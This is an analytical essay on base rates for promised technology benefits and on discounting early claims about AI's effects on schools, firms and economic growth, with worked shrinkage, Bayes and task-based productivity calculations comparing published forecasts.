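Promises about access or use did much better than promises about outcomes. Four of the 16 promises concern access or use: Georgia Tech's degree, M-Pesa's reach, free university courses, and Facebook's value to each user, which people show by continuing to use it. In three of these four cases, the benefit arrived as promised. Of the other 12, one is impossible to judge, and the benefit arrived as promised in only one of the rest. In that case, the prediction that fish prices would converge came from economic theory and gave no size or date, so it was easier to fulfil than a vendor's figure.

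Three of the outcome promises included a number we can check, and the technologies fell short of all three: 20 to 30% more output from electric motors, $81 billion a year from health records, and eight more cancers detected in every hundred.

But only four of the 11 outcome promises brought no gain large enough to matter in practice. Three brought gains that were later or smaller than promised, and three brought gains only under certain conditions. The evidence for those last three is the weakest, and includes results from a single American school district and a disputed estimate from Kenya. Even so, the record suggests that a promised benefit is more likely to be smaller, later or narrower than absent altogether.

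### How little a dozen cases can prove

Suppose someone had collected ten promises and found that none came true. If the true success rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

If each promise independently had a 26% chance of coming true, all ten would fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures are therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a class of technologies in which one promise in four comes true.

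The forecaster also needs a single best estimate, and zero is a poor one, because ten cases can't show that success is impossible. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For no successes in ten cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%, chance of success. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considered every success rate equally likely.

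The same rule gives very different answers for the promises above, depending on how we count them.

| What counts as a case and as a success | Successes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise we can judge; arrived as promised | 4 of 15 | 29% |
| Outcome promises only; arrived as promised | 1 of 11 | 15% |
| Outcome promises only; any real gain | 7 of 11 | 62% |
| The same, with laptops split into five programmes | 7 of 14 | 50% |
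| Eight technologies; every promise arrived as promised | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| The same, with phones and mobile money counted separately | 1 of 9 | 18% |

The fourth row counts Peru, Uruguay, Sweden, Catalonia and Mooresville separately, which adds three failures. The last row counts the fishermen's phones separately from M-Pesa, which adds a technology whose only promised benefit was achieved and nearly doubles the estimate. Cases can reasonably be grouped or counted separately, so a forecaster should choose a method before seeing the estimates.

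The definition of success makes an even larger difference. The 15% rate applies to claims that a technology will deliver the stated gain, and the 62% rate to claims that it will help at least some people. For the first kind of claim, one success in 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 36%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the promises as independent. For example, two of the 11 concern health records in American hospitals, and the same bad software could have hurt both.

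### Memorable failures and forgotten successes

A larger collection would not help much if people chose its cases for the wrong reasons. School laptops and free online courses are easy to remember because their founders promised so much. Spreadsheets and web search have probably saved office workers a great deal of time, but they are so ordinary that few people would think to list them. They also lack a good trial and a famous promise with a date attached, so they fail two of the tests for inclusion in the table.

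This omission could easily change the result. If five such tools had delivered their promised benefits, including them would raise the success rate from 1 in 11 (9%) to 6 in 16 (38%), before any correction for the small sample.

Lists of general-purpose technologies have the opposite bias. They contain only successes, because a technology is called "general-purpose" only after it has spread widely and prompted further inventions. Someone who calls AI general-purpose and then notes that every such technology transformed the economy has assumed most of the conclusion.

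The table also has some of this bias because it includes only widely adopted technologies, which are a minority. Olsen (2023) writes that in education, only a few innovations ever spread through whole school systems. An investor in a new product has to allow for the chance that hardly anyone will use it, and the table can't show how large that chance is.

These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. Samples are a useful check when someone else set the rules for inclusion without regard to the results.

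### What large sets of trials found

The best such sample comes from two organisations that pay for large randomised trials in schools, Britain's Education Endowment Foundation and an American federal evaluation centre. Both require evaluators to register their plans in advance and publish the findings whatever they are. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 of these trials, with 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and the median 0.03. Inglis calculated that, with the average effect, a random pupil from the treated group would outscore a random pupil from the control group 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the programme did nothing.

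People had reason to believe in these ideas. Applicants to the British foundation had to provide evidence that their programme worked, and the American centre tested programmes that the government considered promising.

Only 23% of the trials found a statistically significant gain, but some of the others were too imprecise to show whether the programme worked. The average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a typical trial with an estimate of zero could not rule out a gain of 0.15 SD, which is large compared with the average gain. For each trial, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results would be if the programme worked with how probable they would be if it did nothing. They considered a trial uninformative if neither explanation made the results at least three times as probable as the other did. By this test, 23% of the trials supported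 a benefit, 38% supported no effect, and 40% were uninformative.

The 0.06 SD average is a sensible starting point for assessing a claim that a promising new programme will raise test scores in a rich country. The trials covered many kinds of programme, so the figure is not specific to technology, and it does not apply to wages or health. Even comparisons between tests need care, because a five-point gain is 0.5 SD on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points but 0.2 SD on one with a standard deviation of 25. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* that education researchers should report raw effects for this kind of reason.

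#### Studies by the developer

School administrators often have to rely on studies by the company that sells a programme. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education research. For the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in studies the developer had conducted or funded as in independent studies.

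The comparison is between studies of the same programme, so the gap can't be explained by developers having better programmes to test. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, but could not establish how much of the gap this explains. The ratio is an average for school programmes, so it doesn't show how much any one vendor exaggerates, and the gap may differ for office software.

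#### Published trials and government trials

A similar gap can appear when nobody has a product to sell. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", which kept records of every trial they ran, the average increase was 1.4 points.

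The academics and the nudge units tested different nudges, and the published figure was probably too high to begin with, so the results don't show that programmes lose five-sixths of their effect when governments scale them up. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A trial that small had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 6.3 points. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect was 1.4 points, a small trial could produce a significant result only if chance raised the estimate to roughly three times the true effect.

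DellaVigna and Linos also estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without significant results. In the published 2022 version of their paper, they attributed about 70% of the gap to this selective publication, which the small samples made worse. They attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials more often involved personal contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

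Before the results of the government trials were released, forecasters predicted the average effect. Their median forecast was 4 percentage points, almost three times too high. People who worked on nudges professionally were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. The other forecasters may have relied on the published studies, as most people do when they predict the benefits of a new technology.

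Some programmes get weaker as they grow. Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018), in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching*, combined 60 studies and found that larger coaching programmes had only a fraction of the effect of smaller ones. Good coaches are scarce, whereas software is much easier to copy, but schools still need training and supervision to make software useful, and those are hard to copy too.

### School technology at scale

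No one has published a comparable sample for school technology. *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls*, from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, offers a "back-of-the-envelope evaluation" suggesting that scaling such technology in poorer countries has had little sustained impact. This is the informed opinion of researchers who have studied the subject for a decade, but they give no count or list of cases, so forecasters can't derive a rate from it.

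*Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) cites firmer evidence from an international panel that reviewed more than 13,000 studies in 2023. The panel rated eight kinds of programme in poorer countries as "great" or "good" buys, and none was a technology programme. It listed extra devices without changes in teaching among its "bad buys".

Yet a single rate for all school technology would hide a large difference between hardware and adaptive software. Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025), in *Education Technology*, conclude that programmes built around hardware have consistently failed, but that there is strong evidence for software that adapts lessons to each pupil, especially when it supplements normal teaching. Olsen and Thomas describe one such programme, Mindspark, which pupils in Delhi used after school with a teaching assistant present. It raised maths scores by 0.37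 SD and Hindi by 0.23 SD. They also describe an earlier study in Gujarat, where learning software lowered scores when it replaced teaching and raised them when it supplemented teaching.

If an AI tutor resembles Mindspark, a forecast based on Peru's laptops would be too pessimistic. But a school that plans to replace teaching time with software can't expect Mindspark's results.

### Cost overruns in IT projects

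Data on IT projects are plentiful, but most concern costs. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) reports an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. One project in six ran over by an average of 200%. Those projects contribute about 33 percentage points to the overall average (200 ÷ 6), so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that in a separate sample of 1,355 public-sector projects, the typical project met its budget and finished 24% late.

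Most IT projects cost roughly what their planners expected, but about one in six goes disastrously wrong. If a manager knows of ten earlier projects, there is about a 16% chance (five-sixths to the tenth power) that none of them was a disaster, and the manager may then think disasters don't happen.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, confirmed this pattern in 5,392 projects costing $56.5 billion in total. The overruns followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. They suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part can set off problems in many others. A computer simulation produced the same pattern, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is correct. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2026) suggests two more causes,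 custom-built designs and hasty decisions, and proposes building systems from standard modules as a remedy.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues deliberately left out benefits. Researchers can get costs from a project's accounts, but they usually have to survey people to find out whether the finished system meets its users' needs, and the fixed scales in surveys capture extreme results poorly.

Flyvbjerg and Bester's benefit data do not fill this gap. Conversable Economist (2021) lists the 2,062 projects as bridges, buildings, rapid bus lines, dams, power plants, railways, roads and tunnels, with no IT projects. The 34% shortfall on railways is therefore at best an analogy for software. In about 20% of cases in the same data, according to ENR's *Study*, benefits exceeded the forecast by more than enough to make up for the cost overrun. Denmark's Great Belt bridge had benefits 90% above its forecast,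 twice the overrun on its costs.

Forecasters can therefore use the IT samples for the cost of installing an AI system, but not for what it will achieve.

### How long technologies take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

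| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies have spread increasingly quickly, but newer inventions do not always arrive sooner, as solar power and electric cars show. Countries also don't necessarily use a technology heavily once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the average technology about 53% as intensively as rich countries, although they now use 4G more intensively.

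These lags start at invention, like the lags of several decades often quoted for electricity, so forecasters can't use them as benefit lags. The sample is also biased toward winners, as lists of general-purpose technologies are, because Fink and colleagues selected major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. It gives a reasonable estimate of how fast a successful technology spreads, but not of how likely a new one is to succeed.

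### What the successes had in common

The promises differ greatly from one another in ways the averages don't show, and a forecaster could use those differences to adjust a base rate. The table compares 11 of the 16 promises on four features that might explain why some benefits came and others did not.

| Promise | Who chose to adopt | Reorganisation needed | Removed one main obstacle | Outcome close to the task | Verdict |
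|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones: fish prices | Fishermen | Little | Yes | Yes | As promised |
| M-Pesa: access | Customers | Little | Yes | Yes | As promised |
| Georgia Tech: access | Students | Little | Yes | Yes | As promised |
| M-Pesa: less poverty | Customers | Little | Yes | No | Under certain conditions |
| Motors: more output | Factory owners | Much | No | Yes | Late or smaller |
| Computers: faster growth | Firms | Much | No | No | Late or smaller |
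| Health records: lower spending | Hospitals, with subsidies | Much | No | No | Did not arrive |
| Laptops in Peru | Government | Much | No | No | Did not arrive |
| Free online courses | Students | Little | No | No | Did not arrive |
| Computer-aided detection | Clinics, with extra payments | Little | No | Yes | Did not arrive |
| Facebook: wellbeing | Users | Little | Yes | No | Did not arrive |

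A purchase is better evidence of a benefit when the buyer bears the cost and can easily stop buying. In *From Access to Impact*, Curtiss Wyss and Olsen (2026) studied how governments in South and Southeast Asia choose technology for schools. They found that decisions depended less on evidence than on faith in technology, the wish to look modern, political incentives and pressure from donors and vendors. One interviewee described a ministry keen on a "photo op" with a technology company, after which local officials were left to make the product work. They also cite a survey in which 88% of senior officials from four countries thought technology had supported learning effectively while schools were closed for covid, contrary to the available evidence. They interviewed only 12 people, but their account fits Peru, where the government expanded the laptop programme before it had results.

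However, people who choose for themselves can also be disappointed. Facebook's users joined freely, and their wellbeing did not improve on average.

The need to reorganise seems to explain delays better than failures. All four promises that required a lot of reorganisation came late or not at all. But computer-aided detection required hardly any and still failed, because it did not solve the main problem of telling real cancers from harmless marks. Similarly, free courses removed the price of a university education but did not give students the preparation, support or recognised qualification they needed.

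None of the promised benefits that were far removed from the task the technology performed occurred as stated. This fits the usual pattern, in which a technology has a smaller effect on distant outcomes than on the task itself.

The three promises that arrived as stated share all four features, and none of the other eight has all four. That is encouraging, but anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case turned out, and some entries are debatable. Four yes-or-no features also allow 16 combinations, more than the number of promises, so a pattern like this could easily arise by chance. Aker's study of grain markets in Niger offers a partial check, because phones there had the same four features. Prices did converge, but much less than in Kerala. The four features may therefore help predict whether a benefit will come but be of little use for predicting its size.

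## Discounting an early claim about AI

Base rates help a budget holder only if they change the number in a particular claim. Suppose a vendor tells a school district that its AI tutor will transform maths teaching, and cites a pilot in which pupils with the tutor scored 0.30 standard deviations (SD) higher than pupils without it. The district can estimate how much of that gain to expect in six steps:

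1. Restate the claim as an outcome, a population and a date.
2. Choose at least two reference classes.
3. Shrink the pilot's effect toward the average of each class.
4. Convert the gain on the task into a gain on the wider outcome.
5. Add a lag.
6. Decide in advance what evidence would change the estimate.

### Restating the claim and choosing the classes

The claim that an AI tutor has transformed maths teaching is too vague to check, but the district can check whether pupils in grades six to eight score 0.30 SD higher on the state maths test in June 2029 than they would have without the tutor. It is easy to forget the comparison with what would have happened without the technology. For example, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on whether American productivity growth will average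 more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Official figures will settle the bet, but Brynjolfsson could win it for reasons unrelated to AI.

Large, preregistered school trials are one suitable reference class for the tutor, and their average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. Another is software that adapts to each pupil and supplements ordinary lessons, which has done better. If the district plans to replace lessons with the tutor, only the trials are a fair comparison.

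Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, suggest three models for claims about a whole economy. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, and left output per hour permanently higher. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology, so further inventions kept its effect going for longer. The microscope helped people make discoveries. A forecaster who treats AI as a light bulb should expect productivity growth to return to its old rate once most firms use it.

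### Shrinking the pilot's result

Shrinkage pulls an early estimate toward the average of comparable cases, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

estimate = class average + *w* × (pilot result − class average)

*w* = variance within the class ÷ (variance within the class + variance of the pilot's error)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a very precise pilot and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Suppose the true effects of programmes in the class have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their average of 0.06, and the pilot has a standard error of 0.10, about what a trial with 400 pupils would have. Squaring the standard deviation and the standard error gives a variance of 0.01 for each.

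| Errors the district allows for | Weight on the pilot | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 1/2 | 0.06 + 1/2 × 0.24 = 0.18 SD |
| Chance and an equal variance for bias | 0.01 ÷ 0.03 = 1/3 | 0.06 + 1/3 × 0.24 = 0.14 SD |

The district should allow for bias because the pilot may have used keen teachers or a test that closely matched the tutor's exercises. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the reference-class average, so the pilot still provides some evidence. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about −0.02 to 0.30 SD.

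Adding a variance for bias assumes that the pilot's result is as likely to be too low as too high. If the vendor ran the pilot, the result is more likely to be too high, because effects in developers' studies of school programmes are 1.7 times as large as in independent ones. Dividing both the result and its standard error by 1.7 gives 0.18 and 0.06, and shrinking the adjusted result gives about 0.15 SD. If the district also added the full variance for bias, it would discount the result twice for the same bias.

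The choice of reference class can matter more than either correction. If the average for adaptive software were 0.20 SD, with the same variances and an allowance for bias, the estimate would be 0.23 SD instead of 0.14. The district should report both estimates and explain which class it thinks fits better.

The formula also assumes that effects within a class follow a bell curve. If most programmes do nothing and a few work very well, it will discount the good ones too much. A second trial is the best way to find out whether the tutor is one of the few that work very well.

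### From the pilot to the district, and from a task to a firm

Suppose the pilot measured only pupils who used the tutor as intended, and 60% of the district's pupils will do so. The average gain across all pupils is 0.14 × 0.60, or about 0.08 SD. If the gain takes three years to appear and the contract lasts five, pupils benefit for only two years. The district should compare the full price with a gain of 0.08 SD in those two years. The 0.08 figure may be slightly too low, because the large trials in the reference class already included pupils who barely used the programme.

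Firms can use the same kind of calculation. Suppose a law firm hears that AI cuts the time needed to draft a contract by 40%. Drafting takes 25% of its lawyers' hours, and they use AI for half of it:

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.05

The firm saves 5% of its lawyers' hours. If checking the drafts takes 2% of their hours, the net saving is 3%. The firm's output rises only if the lawyers spend the saved hours on work that clients want.

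The lag between adoption and benefits depends on how much a firm must reorganise. In past rollouts, it was eight to ten years from wide adoption for technologies that required new ways of working, and almost zero for those that removed a single obstacle. A lawyer can use AI to save time on a draft today, but the firm could take years to develop a new way of staffing and pricing cases.

### Two forecasts from one formula

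Economists extend this calculation to the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, did so in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used his formula with different inputs:

gain in total factor productivity (TFP) = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value produced

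The last term is included because AI saves labour costs in this model, and these are only part of the cost of production. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation for three scenarios up to 2030. The table uses the comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
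|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

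Korinek and colleagues measure cost savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means costs fall by about 55%. Their gains come from a fuller model, so they differ slightly from the product of the four inputs.

For the two ten-year forecasts, the multiplication is:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%

The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three, because the ratios between the inputs (3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07) multiply together. Aghion and Bunel get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they use the lowest and highest input values they found in the literature.

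The largest disagreement is about how much work AI can affect. Acemoglu relied on a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel chose a study of which abilities AI shares with workers. That study gave a figure of about 60% of tasks for the United States, and Aghion and Bunel assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. This broader measure may include jobs that overlap with AI's abilities but in which AI would save little time.

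Aghion and Bunel are more convincing about the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that cheaper computing will make no further tasks worth automating. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the share would reach about 50% after ten years, according to the same study's projections.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two studies, one of customer support and one of professional writing. Aghion and Bunel also included an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow. Later trials of customer support and programming have mostly found smaller gains than either average, but they used models that are now old.

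Workers' reports offer a rough check on these forecasts. Multiplying only the first three inputs gives the share of labour costs that AI saves after ten years, which is 1.2% for Acemoglu and 12% for Aghion and Bunel. American workers reported in August 2026 that AI was saving 2.1% of all work hours. Unless workers overestimate the saving by more than two-thirds, Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is already too low. But reported savings have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 2024. At that pace they would reach about 4% in 2034, a third of what Aghion and Bunel expect. This would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Better models could speed this up considerably.

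The formula also leaves a lot out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate omits AI's help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth permanently. They also omit the possibility that the few large firms that control much of the data and computing power could slow growth by keeping new competitors out.

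Acemoglu has recently been cautious about how quickly AI will take effect, but he does not dismiss it. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, he predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He told Fortune (2026) in June that large gains from automation were possible but "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed". In October he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in an exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

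### Growth in earlier waves

Aghion and Bunel's other method skips the tasks and assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did.

| Growth in output per hour, per year | Before the wave | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) |
| Digital technology in the United States | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) |

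Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, because growth rose by 0.8 points in the digital wave and by 1.3 points in the electricity wave. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so these figures should exceed a forecast for total factor productivity.

This is reference class forecasting with only two cases, both successes. It also attributes all of the acceleration to the technology. Damron's evidence from cotton mills suggests that installing motors explains only part of the 1920s boom. Part of the digital boom came from the industry that made the computers. If the technologies caused half of the acceleration, the range falls to 0.4 to 0.65 points a year.

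The timing is even less certain. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about 30 years from its invention to raise productivity. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so they expect it to have its effects within the next few years. Counting 30 years from the release of ChatGPT instead would put those effects around 2052.

### What missing evidence is worth

A forecaster may have to wait years for a good study, and must decide how much to lower an estimate in the meantime. Suppose a claimed benefit starts with a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, there is an 80% chance that nobody could have shown it yet. If it is absent, there is a 95% chance of the same silence, and a 5% chance that some study has wrongly found a benefit. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the benefit is real, given that no evidence has appeared:

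(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.40 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 46%

The estimate barely falls, because researchers were likely to have found no benefit yet whether or not one existed. A lack of evidence becomes more informative as researchers have more time to look. If a real benefit would have only a 30% chance of going undetected after ten years, the same calculation lowers the estimate to 24%.

A forecaster should make one update for the whole period of silence rather than repeat the first update every quarter. The silence in each quarter has mostly the same cause, which is that nobody has finished a suitable study. Ten repetitions would wrongly treat each quarter as independent evidence and reduce the chance from 50% to about 15%.

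A lack of published evidence counts more against a claim when the claimant could easily have produced some. A vendor with millions of users can give a new feature to a random half of them and compare the results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a trial would have been published by now if the benefit were real, and a 10% chance if it were not. The absence of a published trial then lowers the probability that the benefit is real from 50% to 31%.

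A measured null result is more informative than no measurement. But most firms still use AI lightly, so the small national effect that Carollo and colleagues found is weak evidence about firms that come to use it heavily.

#### Setting the triggers

Before results arrive, forecasters should decide what would change their estimate, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

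Those triggers measure what AI can do, so a benefit forecast needs other triggers that measure outcomes. The school district could agree to raise its estimate if an independent trial finds a gain of at least 0.20 SD on the state test, and to cancel the contract if the top of the trial's confidence interval is below 0.05 SD. For the national economy, Brynjolfsson argued in February that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, which gives others a way to check his claim.

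### Is AI different?

Applying these rates and lags to AI assumes that it will behave like the older technologies. People have predicted a break from history before. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His failure shows that an exponential curve is not enough to justify such a forecast, though today's forecasters could still be right.

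#### Reasons to expect a break

AI differs most obviously from earlier technologies in how fast it is being adopted. In July 2026 a group of economists including Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek warned that AI could reshape the economy at unprecedented speed (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). However, the lags recorded for past technologies run from wide adoption to the benefits, so faster adoption makes the lag start sooner but doesn't by itself shorten it. A third of American workers used generative AI in 2024, so a lag as long as the one for computers would end in about 2032.

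Users of AI also need little new equipment, which is a better reason to expect a shorter lag. Factory owners delayed unit drive partly because their old buildings still worked, whereas office workers can open a chatbot on the computers they already have. But Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says in Zhao Ying's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that large companies may see little effect until they reorganise their data and give the models the necessary background.

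AI also improves within months. McCrory says the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months. At that rate, the range would double three to six times during a two-year trial, so the results may describe software that nobody uses any more. Forecasters should therefore give old AI results less weight, whether they were good or bad. A disappointing trial from early 2025 is weak evidence about current models, and so is a successful pilot that depended on a feature the vendor has since removed.

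The most important difference is that AI may do some of the reorganising itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories and laptops could not retrain teachers. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, the economist Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish between AI that is competent at individual tasks and AI that can also coordinate work within a firm. If AI can coordinate work, it could carry out much of the complementary investment that delayed the gains from motors and computers. Fortune reports that Brynjolfsson has found a small group of users who already automate whole streams of work with AI agents. AI that speeds up research could also raise growth for much longer than a tool that only speeds up production, and AI's recent results in mathematics make this more plausible.

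#### Reasons to expect the usual delays

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. It groups AI with electricity and semiconductors, although AI may automate many tasks that once seemed beyond any machine.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly, and regulators and users are cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. New models can therefore arrive every few months while hospitals and courts change more slowly.

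In his July essay, Acemoglu recalls that the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking had reached 95% accuracy by 1997. Consumers still gained little from it over the next 20 years because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. A forecaster who looked only at its accuracy would have predicted the benefits about two decades too early.

Frey argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier computer tools mostly avoided. A search engine helped people find documents faster, and a spreadsheet's arithmetic was reliable. AI produces the document itself and can make plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed an emergency court filing but missed invented citations, which opposing lawyers then found. Frey also warns that firms that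 hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts may later lack people who can check AI's work.

This bottleneck matters most where errors are serious and hard to spot. It matters less for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, or for software with thorough tests. Frey also relies on METR's first trial of programmers, which found that AI slowed them down, a result that is now out of date. But his point about institutions does not depend on how good the models are. Courts, insurers and professional bodies have to decide who is responsible for AI's mistakes, and they work more slowly than software companies.

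AI researchers once expected a long gap between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Many forecasters now expect much earlier dates, and the answers depended heavily on how the survey worded its questions. Even so, the 69-year gap suggests that respondents did not expect the use of AI to follow automatically from its invention.

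#### How much work would have to change

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can raise growth. Suppose AI does 30% of all work instantly and at no cost, while the other 70% takes as long as before and the economy needs both in the same proportions. Output per hour rises to 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.43 times its old level. Spread over ten years, that gain is about 3.6% a year. For a gain of 10% a year over the same decade, AI would have to do about 61% of all work instantly.

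The calculation is too pessimistic if people shift their spending toward the goods that AI makes cheap, or if AI invents better ways to do the remaining work. It is too optimistic if using AI requires new checking and supervision. It still explains how a person can be very impressed by AI yet doubt that double-digit growth is near.

On balance, the older technologies are the right starting point for forecasting the benefits of AI that people use as a tool in existing jobs. They are a much poorer guide to AI that can run whole projects or reorganise firms, because none of them could do either.

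### How far apart the forecasts are

Published forecasts differ by far more than a factor of ten. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast this view with those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025) quotes a forecast by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who built on Acemoglu's method. The table also includes McCrory's estimate, which is based on the time users of Anthropic's models save on their tasks.

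| Forecaster | What they expect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth 0.07 points a year higher | 10 years |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | TFP growth 0.3 to 0.9 points a year higher | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | TFP growth 0.68 points a year higher | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, from earlier waves | Labour productivity growth 0.8 to 1.3 points a year higher | 10 years |
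| McCrory | Labour productivity growth 1.8 points a year higher | 10 years |
| Moll and Imas | Total GDP growth of 4 to 5% a year | 10 to 15 years |
| Amodei | Total GDP growth of 10 to 15% a year | No date given |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Total GDP growth of 15% a year | By 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | Total GDP growth that could exceed 30% a year | The decade ahead |

The first five numbers are additions to growth, while the others are totals that include the growth an economy would have had anyway. The extreme scenario shows what would follow from its assumptions and is not a prediction. McCrory, Amodei and Korinek's group all work for Anthropic, which benefits if people expect a lot from AI, though the group also published a modest scenario.

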